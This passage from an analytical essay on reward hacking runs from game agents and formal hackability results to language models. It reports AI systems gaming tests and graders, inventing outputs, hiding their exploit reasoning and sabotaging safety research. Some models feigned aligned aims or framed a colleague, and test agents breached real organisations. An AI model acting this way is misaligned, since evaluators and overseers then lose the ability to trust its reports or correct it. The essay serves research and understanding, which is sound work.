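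In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a dropped lamp caused an explosion that burned a boy, and the judges placed liability on the people responsible for leaving the lamp there. We might call a leaking lamp faulty, and an agent or a simulator can be faulty in the same sense. The word describes a defect that someone should repair, without implying that the object behaved carelessly.

Penalties change what agents do, much as blame changes what people do, but their effect is narrower. According to the deterrence theory of negligence that Kamin and Rachlinski describe, making careless people pay leads others to take sensible precautions. This depends on people foreseeing the harm and looking for ways to avoid it, including ways that no court has mentioned. A designer who adds a penalty for circling only makes circling less rewarding. When Ofria's system deleted organisms for replicating too fast, the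 survivors included some that replicated slowly only while he was testing them.

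## Could a better reward have prevented them?

Calling a reward an error implies that the designers could have chosen a correct one. In CoastRunners, they could have given a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 for everything else, which expresses the aim of the race. But such a reward gives an untrained agent little to learn from, so engineers often want a substitute that speeds up learning and is still safe to maximise. Mathematicians have some results on when such substitutes exist.

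### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

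In that case, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no pair of policies under consideration has this property, the rewards are *unhackable*. Unhackable rewards can still give two policies equal proxy returns when their true returns differ, or the reverse.

The answer depends on which policies we consider. With the numbers invented earlier for the boat, circling the lagoon forever is worth 284 points after discounting, while running the course is worth 88. Let the true return be 1 for finishing the course and 0 otherwise.

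| Policy | True return | Game score | Score plus a finishing bonus of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the course | 1 | 88 | 307 |
| Circle the lagoon | 0 | 284 | 284 |

The game score would be a safe proxy if the boat could only idle or run the course. It becomes hackable once the boat can also circle in the lagoon, because circling scores 196 points more than running the course but loses the race.

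The bonus of 400 makes the score unhackable again for these three policies. But suppose the boat can also choose at random between them at the start of each run. A boat that finishes nine runs in ten and idles in the tenth earns 276 on average, which is less than the 284 for circling, even though the circling boat never finishes. With a bigger bonus, some boat that finishes less often will still score below the circling one. The score is unhackable for all such mixtures only if circling earns exactly as much as idling, and then it is just the true reward on a different scale.

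Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally for environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In their abstract, they shorten this to the condition that one reward must be constant. The same result holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

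The result does not carry over to finite sets of policies, because Skalse and colleagues showed that any such set whose policies don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

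The theorem still allows correct rewards, including the true reward itself and the true reward with potential-based shaping added. It rules out a guarantee for anything simpler, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, since training may not come near the policies that cause the trouble. Their definition also counts pairs of rewards that nobody would worry about, such as a pair where hacking would require an agent to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

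*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a looser one. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary reference policy encounters. Hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. With a competent human player as the reference, the plain game score still fails because its best policy never finishes the course, while the score with the bonus passes because its best policy does finish.

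By this standard, the people who trained the boat could have chosen any of many adequate rewards, although a bonus of 400 is adequate only for discount factors close to the one used to calculate these numbers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) covers correcting a faulty reward instead of replacing it, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in the looser sense.

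### Experts with a correct reward at hand

Booth and colleagues found that 53% of 30 practitioners had failed to encode a toy task in their rewards. The experiment is a good test of whether "error" is the right word for such failures, because every participant could have used a correct reward, one point for each step on which the agent wasn't hungry. That was the performance measure itself, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added rewards for something else.

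The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten with the best-performing submissions would earn an extra \$10. The first twelve struggled on a six-by-six grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the rest a four-by-four grid.

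Whether a reward worked often depended on the map. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 14 did when they lay in opposite corners. At least 11 people had therefore written a reward that worked in the first layout but failed in the second.

Knowing about the danger didn't always prevent it. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the same participant's reward function gave half a point for every step in that state. When food and water were far apart, the best policy under it was to stay hungry and not thirsty.

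People also discarded good rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that reached a cumulative true score of 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that reached 1,031. The discount factor could matter as much as the algorithm. In a separate computational test, the same reward function averaged at least about 86,000 with a discount of 0.8 and at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

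The study was limited to one grid world and one hour, and it counted anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning in depth as an expert. For that task, though, "error" is a fair description, because the correct reward was simple, known and learnable. Booth and colleagues note that in many settings specifying the true measure is the hard part, and their method would not apply there.

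### The same faulty reward with stronger agents

A flawed reward can still be good enough for the agent that trains on it. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022, in the experiments that included the blocked highway ramp. They trained agents on a faulty proxy, varied the agents' capability in four ways, and scored them on the true reward.

| What they increased | Setting | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the true reward |
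|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | All four simulators | Usually rose | Fell for five of nine proxies |
| Training steps | The plane game *Riverraid*, with too small a penalty for jerky flying | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Cars on a highway | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | An epidemic, with more testing of the population | No clear change | Fell slightly |

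The second row complicates the count of five in nine. Pan and colleagues list the *Riverraid* proxy with the small penalty among the four that did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it did harm. A lack of harm as networks grow therefore does not show that a proxy is safe.

Some of the five harmful cases are open to dispute. In the epidemic simulation, modelled on Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social restrictions. The proxy left out political cost, a penalty in the true reward for imposing restrictions before people could see many signs of illness. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The true reward fell only because of this penalty, and a health official might well prefer the larger network's policy.

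The fifth case, a simulated patient with diabetes, is similar. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the treatment cost the patient more. That objective is reasonable for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but not for every patient.

The highway is the clearest case, since nobody wants a car that never leaves the ramp. It also had the worst proxy, the only one that Pan and colleagues found to be negatively correlated with the true reward.

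Later evidence from language models is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written description of the whole program and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. The measure was the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

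Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that did better on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. This is roughly the reverse of the highway result. But a gap also opens when a model honestly tries to connect the features and fails, so stronger models may have smaller gaps because they are better programmers. In some cases, the model did not make an honest attempt. One "compiler", for example, was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

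The agents in the two experiments also had different information. The highway agent received nothing during training that distinguished a short commute from a high average speed, so extra capacity could only help it raise the speed. In *SpecBench* the agents had read what the finished program was for, so a more capable model could use its ability to serve that purpose.

Other kinds of strength did not help the coding agents. When Zhao and colleagues let them spend more steps revising and searching, the gap didn't reliably shrink, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The gap at the 90th percentile also rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

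*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two models from the same family on a benchmark of exploits by tool-using models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family and does not infer a general effect of scale. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both model size and reward, and found that a larger model and a better reward each reduced exploits. The lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward, was still 11.9%.

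Any prediction about "stronger" models therefore needs to specify what "stronger" means. On this thin evidence, greater general ability tends to reduce exploits when the model has been told the task's purpose, while more optimization against the flawed score can increase them.

### Three ways to avoid writing the reward

The three remedies that OpenAI proposed in 2016 all get the objective from somewhere other than an engineer's formula.

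*Learning from demonstrations* would very probably have stopped the circling. But an imitator learns to do what people do, and the benchmark was meant to test how well an algorithm could play. Imitation also doesn't work for a body that no person can operate, so nobody could have shown Sims's block creatures how to swim.

*Transfer* from similar games would probably have favoured finishing too. Clark and Amodei worried that it could extrapolate wrongly from one game to another. They also worried that a neural network doing the inferring could have blind spots, inputs to which it assigns a high reward for no sensible reason, and that an agent might find them. Somebody also has to decide which games count as similar, and that choice becomes part of the specification and can be wrong in the same ways. Their post reports no test of transfer.

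*Human feedback* went furthest. Six months after the boat post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a system in which three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to raise a predicted reward, which comes from a neural network.
2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip in each pair.
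3. The system adjusts the reward network to fit all the choices collected so far.

The third step needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. If the network's predicted rewards add up to $A$ over one clip and $B$ over the other, the assumed probability that the person picks the first is

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}.$$

If two clips have predicted reward totals of 3 and 2, the system predicts about a 73% chance that the person will pick the first. If the person keeps picking the second, the system lowers the first total and raises the second until its predictions fit the person's choices.

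Agents learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts, without ever receiving the game score. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a human judge made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. So for some tasks, people can recognise good behaviour quickly but struggle to write a good reward. Human judgement was the better choice for these tasks, and a designer who insisted on a formula would be making an avoidable mistake.

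The learned reward is still a proxy, a network's estimate of what people would prefer, and an agent can drift into behaviour that the network scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting such weaknesses, because people then judged the odd new behaviour. Reward networks trained only once lack this protection. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models, of the kind used to train language models, on pairs of answers, one genuine and one designed to exploit the model. The models scored the genuine answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

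### The robot hand

Continued feedback protects against a network that predicts people's preferences wrongly, but it doesn't help when the people themselves are mistaken, as happened in the same project.

OpenAI trained the simulated hand mentioned earlier, which hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. The judge saw only a flat picture and could not tell how far the hand was from the object. The reward network learned to predict, quite accurately, the judge's approval of this picture. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judge estimate depth.

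The post describes such agents as adopting policies that "trick the evaluators". As with Ofria's organisms, selection alone could produce that result, because the judge preferred clips in which the hand happened to line up with the object, and the algorithm made that position more likely.

In the terms used earlier for simulators, this was a fault in the implementation of the measure. Whether the hand holds the object is the right thing to score, but one camera view isn't enough to determine it. The repair changed what the judge could see and left the learning method alone. This better measure was easy to find because the researchers already knew what grasping looks like and could tell, on closer inspection, that the robot wasn't doing it. OpenAI described the general limit of the method, which is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

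### When people reward the means

Learned rewards can go wrong even when the judge sees everything and makes no mistakes. Marklund and colleagues, whose 2025 paper contains the three-state model of an agent that stays at a waypoint, traced one cause to how people compare clips. A person choosing between two clips considers where each one leaves the agent, because that affects how well it can do later. The standard formula for learning rewards from such choices assumes that they reflect only the reward earned during the clips.

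Suppose two clips of the boat start from the same place and only finishing matters. One ends with the boat just short of the finish line, the other with the boat drifting away from it. Neither boat has earned any true reward, but any sensible judge picks the first clip. The formula can explain that choice only by assigning reward to the place just before the line. Suppose finishing is worth 100 and the judge values that place at 99 because the boat is close to finishing. If the learned reward gives 99 for every step there, a boat that waits for ten steps collects 990, while a boat that crosses the line ends the race and collects nothing more.

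Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. The setting assumes that people always compare single steps from the same starting point, that the comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which can still make the worst policy score best. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the assumption about what a choice means is wrong.

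They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from professional transcripts would probably give credit for the one-minute exercise. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI scores highest by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues expect a responsible company to notice and fix this, and then perhaps to find the AI repeating another intermediate step instead. This resembles Krčah's experience with his jumping creatures, except that the faulty score here is learned rather than written by an engineer.

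### How much a designer would have to specify

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accept that most known exploits are harmless and that designers can typically resolve them by changing the objective. But they worry about an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, nearly any such reward leads to catastrophe unless it contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want.

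They measure the information in bits. If a designer conveys preferences in a message of $k$ bits, the resulting proxy $\hat r$ can share at most $k$ bits of information with the true reward $r^{*}$:

$$k \ge I(r^{*};\hat r).$$

A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit of information, so the 900 comparisons used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip supplied at most 900 bits. That was plenty for a robot that could do little except move its joints. An agent able to rearrange much of the world could reach far more outcomes, and the feedback would have to rule out the bad ones.

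The proof assumes perfect maximisation, which no trained agent achieves, and a fixed reward, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept updating theirs. Under the proof's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, so the danger comes only from competence. Limiting what the agent can do may therefore be another remedy. Marklund and colleagues show that the right limit averts catastrophe and gives valuable results.

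In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, keeping the network small was such a limit. But an engineer would still have to find the right size, and the true reward dropped suddenly, with little warning. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors that compared a new policy with a trusted smaller one, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one of the tasks.

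## Exploits by language models that can state what the user wanted

The boat and the block creatures received only a score, with no explanation of its purpose. A language model also receives a request in words, so researchers can compare what the user asked for, what the test or grader rewards, and what the user wanted. They can ask the model about the difference, and they can often read its reasoning, since many recent models write it out before they answer.

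*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight test settings that distinguish the three. In one, a model has to complete several short tasks and save its answers, and a program checks only that every answer is there in the right format. One task is to summarize an article, but the file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, noticed this, read the checking program, and made up a summary in the required format, though anyone who wanted a summary would rather have been told that the article was missing.

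Four of the other settings work in a similar way:

| Setting | The request | What scores well | The exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Record the confirmed sales | Reaching a quota that the valid sales can't reach | Recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Share a rating link when the conversation ends | High ratings | Leaving out the link for hostile customers |
| Email | Mark which emails the user should read | The user's good opinion of the assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
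| Coding | Solve a problem and pass its tests | Passing every test, including one that is wrong | Submitting code that satisfies the wrong test |

In the customer service setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure the exploit by comparing how often a model leaves out the link with hostile customers and with friendly ones. If a model did so in 40% of hostile conversations and 10% of friendly ones, they would record an exploit rate of 30%. The instruction is the same in both cases, so unclear wording can't easily explain the gap. Tact might explain it, since many people would hesitate to ask a furious customer for a rating.

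Every leading model tested, all from 2025, exploited the task at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least.

### What the models write about their exploits

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints notes that OpenAI's models wrote during training. One set of notes ends a discussion of the tests with "Let's hack." Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention an instruction not to exploit a test and then exploit it anyway. The older cases lacked this kind of evidence that a model is aware of an instruction when it acts against it.

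Other explanations that models give for their exploits are harder to interpret. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models gave an explicit rationale for 72% of exploits, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does this may be making excuses, or it may have misjudged what the user would accept.

Some exploits by language models need no understanding. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins for no apparent reason. According to OpenAI, whose account Rogero summarizes, the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used those answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit. Selection produced this habit much as it produced Sims's toppling towers.

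*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that exploits are no longer just "localized implementation bugs" now that models can reason about how people evaluate them. The goblins are an example of an exploit that didn't involve this ability.

The notes may also become less informative with training. Rogero reports that when developers penalize a model for writing about exploits, it can learn to hide the reasoning and keep exploiting. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did not penalize the notes in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but some of their models still worked on the problem honestly in their notes and then submitted an exploit. This happened more often when the training penalized the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

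### How much the wording of the request matters

Palisade Research's chess study became a test case for whether bad instructions explain such behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the study, in which Bondarenko and colleagues had models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason at length before answering, tried this only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail.

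Critics of the study, including the commenter with the landscapers, thought its instruction to win was too loose to reveal a defect in the models. The differences between models count somewhat against this, because the same instruction led some to tamper unprompted and others to play on. But the design also forced a choice between honesty and the goal, since a model that played honestly would almost certainly fail at its task. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* presents this as the main difference from its own experiments, which don't force that choice. The chess study therefore shows what some models do when honest work is almost certain to fail, but provides much less evidence about how they behave when it can succeed.

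METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, varied the wording directly. In June 2025 it reported that recent leading models were exploiting the tests it used to evaluate them, and Rogero reprints its results for five versions of a prompt:

| What the prompt added | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
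| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero names neither the model nor the number of runs. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so there could have been as few as twenty runs for each prompt. In that case, the gap between 80% and 95% would be three runs, too few to conclude that appealing to the designer's intention makes cheating more likely. The high rate in every row is more informative, because "Please do not cheat" is a clear request and it made no difference.

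Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results with more specific prohibitions. They told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, such as sharing the rating link selectively. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only a little in the coding settings.

They also gave models an honest alternative to exploiting the task. When the instructions in the data-entry setting said to skip any task that couldn't be solved, exploit rates dropped below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which dropped to 7%. This is strong evidence for the designer-error reading, since one added sentence removed nearly all of the exploits. A similar alternative helped less in the coding settings.

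A weakness of these repairs, which the paper acknowledges, is that the researchers knew the exploit in advance because they had planted it. A developer usually wouldn't know it. METR's general requests are closer to what a developer could write without that knowledge, and they achieved little. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different models, though, so specificity may not fully explain the difference.

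### Exploits after reasoning training

One way to test the misaligned-optimization reading is to keep the specification fixed and strengthen the optimizer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to this by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, which trains a model to reason at length. The second model exploited the test settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A relative increase of 170% would raise an exploit rate of 20% to 54%.

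The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Developers train these models heavily on coding problems, so the models may have learned exploits there and carried them over. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't check this without the training records. They also found that some earlier models weren't capable enough to complete the more complicated tasks, so they couldn't exploit them. Part of the increase therefore comes from greater ability.

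More reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the rate went down.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models use more exploits, as the *SpecBench* results already suggested. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* showed the same pattern, except among Claude models. Because the two exceptions are different model families, how a developer trains its models probably matters as much as how capable they are.

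Rogero also describes a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is better evidence for the misaligned-optimization reading than any of the older exploits, because o3 had information about both the measure and the intention. The study does not settle whether o3 valued reward for its own sake, which Turner distinguishes from finding unintended solutions.

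### The same exploit with and without permission

Language models train on a lot of human writing about cheating before they train on tests, so learning to exploit a test might teach them more than how to pass it.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't appear in the original experiments when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

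MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect from exploits in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Golechha and colleagues, who reproduced the experiment, the Anthropic researchers first taught models about certain exploits, either through the prompt or by training them on invented documents describing them. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, using tests that a model could pass without solving the problem. Finally, they put the models into unrelated scenarios and watched for misconduct.

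In those scenarios, models that had learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. The Decoder, a news site, reports that a model that had to write a tool for detecting misalignment produced a weak one, probably to avoid detection. After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work.

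In some training runs, Anthropic's researchers told the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned the exploit but didn't go on to misbehave elsewhere. The Decoder reported the other side of the finding in its headline, that strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that only an exploit could pass, and ran each condition five times. They then scored the models on eight kinds of misconduct in simulated conversations and on two longer scenarios. In one, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can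 fabricate a violation.

| Training condition | Learned the exploit? | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | Rose clearly |
| Faulty tests, with a prompt permitting the exploit | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned the exploit |
| Repaired tests | No | Stayed low |

One of the permitting prompts contained the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The same faulty tests rewarded the same behaviour in the first two conditions, so the prompt must be the reason only one group of models went on to misbehave elsewhere.

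The reason for this effect is less certain, and Rogero calls it poorly understood. Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computation earned it suggests an explanation. If a model exploits a test and associates doing so with cheating, the update may strengthen a general disregard for what people want. If the prompt permits the exploit, the update may mostly strengthen the model's tendency to follow the prompt.

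The experiment gives some support to both readings. If the specification includes the prompt, the original condition contradicted itself, because it rewarded something that a reasonable reader would think the developers didn't want. Repairing the tests or permitting the exploit removes the contradiction, and both changes prevented the wider misconduct. A defender of the designer-error reading can fairly call this a fault in the specification with two known repairs.

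But the fault also affected behavior far outside the task. A bad coding test made a model more willing to frame a colleague in a trading firm, whereas the circling boat gave no reason to expect worse behavior in other games. A developer who checked only the model's code would have missed the change. The exploit is therefore evidence about the system, at least when the model learned it without permission.

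The misaligned-optimization reading doesn't quite fit the wider misconduct either, because it concerns optimizers that pursue what people measure, and no test rewarded the models for sabotage or blackmail. The models had generalized from what training did reward, so their misconduct is closer to CoinRun's agent running past its coin than to the boat circling for points.

### Replications and limits

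The closest replication before Jose and Stastny's had weaker results. In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reported findings from four openly available models. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, the models usually learned to exploit the tests anyway. The misconduct that followed was inconsistent. One of the worst runs averaged 12.8% across six tests of misconduct, but its rate was 65% on the test about framing a colleague and averaged about 2.4% on the other five.

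Golechha and colleagues' version of inoculation didn't reproduce Anthropic's result. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misconduct of the prompts they tried. When a reader pointed this out, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions. Inoculation can't show much benefit when misconduct is rare, so their result weakens the case for it less than it might seem to.

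*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the claim that misconduct spreads, but not the claim about the effect of permission. During training on coding tasks, it tracked a measure of how far a model had adopted the flawed test as its objective. Misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding rose about 45 training steps after that measure did. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, but the order in which these rose makes a coincidence less likely. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one condition and holds the others fixed.

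Inoculation may also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on harmful material, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions, but the misconduct came back when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. They found the same weakness when they mixed harmless examples into the harmful ones, when they trained on harmless examples afterwards, and when the insecure code was requested for teaching purposes. These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the training resembled Anthropic's more closely.

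*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that exploitation depended on the prompt. It trained two small models with an added instruction that pointed to a loophole, and they exploited it nearly every time. Without the instruction, they almost stopped. That is reassuring when the instruction is absent, but less so when a user writes something similar.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment raises a further doubt about what makes an exploit acceptable "to the model". They wanted to know whether a model could learn beforehand that exploits were permitted, so that developers would not need to give permission during later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own exploits.

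After training on the faulty tests, the models that had read documents became more misaligned than those that had read none. The combined misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gave the largest difference, so a random division would have a 1/126 chance, or about 0.8%, of producing it.

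The documents caused some misconduct before any reinforcement learning, but learning the exploits caused much more. Jose and Stastny attribute this to a link between reward hacking and bad character in the model's original training text. They think the documents changed what the model said without breaking that link. They tested this with other documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The model had no strong prior association between the two. This time the documents worked, and the model gave consequentialist reasons far more often after learning to exploit the tests.

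A model's answers about its exploits don't reliably predict what it will learn from them. Most of what we know about language models' intentions comes from asking them or reading their notes. In this experiment, the model described the exploit as harmless and was sincere by every test the researchers gave it, but the exploit still changed it for the worse. The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny think a larger or more careful set of documents might work better.

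### How evaluators count an exploit

An evaluator who scores a model has to decide whether to count an exploit as a success. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defines cheating as scoring better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods not allowed in the task.

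| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can produce such different time horizons. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator drops the five cheating runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so this task is longer than the model's time horizon on the first count and shorter on the second. Across the whole suite, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t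 measure it* describes as having over 100 tasks, such choices change the time horizon by a factor of more than twenty.

Counting exploits as successes assumes that the task was to get a high score. Counting them as failures assumes that the task was to do the intended work, but treats a model that wouldn't do that work as one that couldn't. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. It also believes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the number of exploits depends partly on the evaluator.

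Other evaluators face the same choice when the misconduct is less obvious. In June 2026 Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of programming problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found a known solution instead of working one out. Doing this at work would save a programmer time. It makes the benchmark score meaningless only because the benchmark is meant to test problem-solving ability.

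GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that more dangerous tendencies would also have shown up. METR added that a future model that cheated much less could worry it more, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. By this argument, a fall in the number of exploits could mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and outsiders without access to a company's internal systems can't tell which. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, and METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.

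In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed its models' breaches to misconfigured evaluations, whereas a *Fortune* headline put the fault in the agents by calling the Hugging Face case a "rogue AI attack". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also uses the word "rogue", but in the technical term "rogue deployment", which refers to agents that run autonomously without human knowledge.

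## What the old examples can show about future systems

People who warn about advanced AI were citing the boat race and the falling creatures before language models produced exploits of their own. The usual argument gets from a boat in a lagoon to a serious danger in four steps:

1. Optimizers find gaps between what designers measure and what they intend.
2. Designers can't close every gap.
3. Stronger optimizers find more gaps.
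4. Some gaps will matter in the world, and people won't correct them in time.

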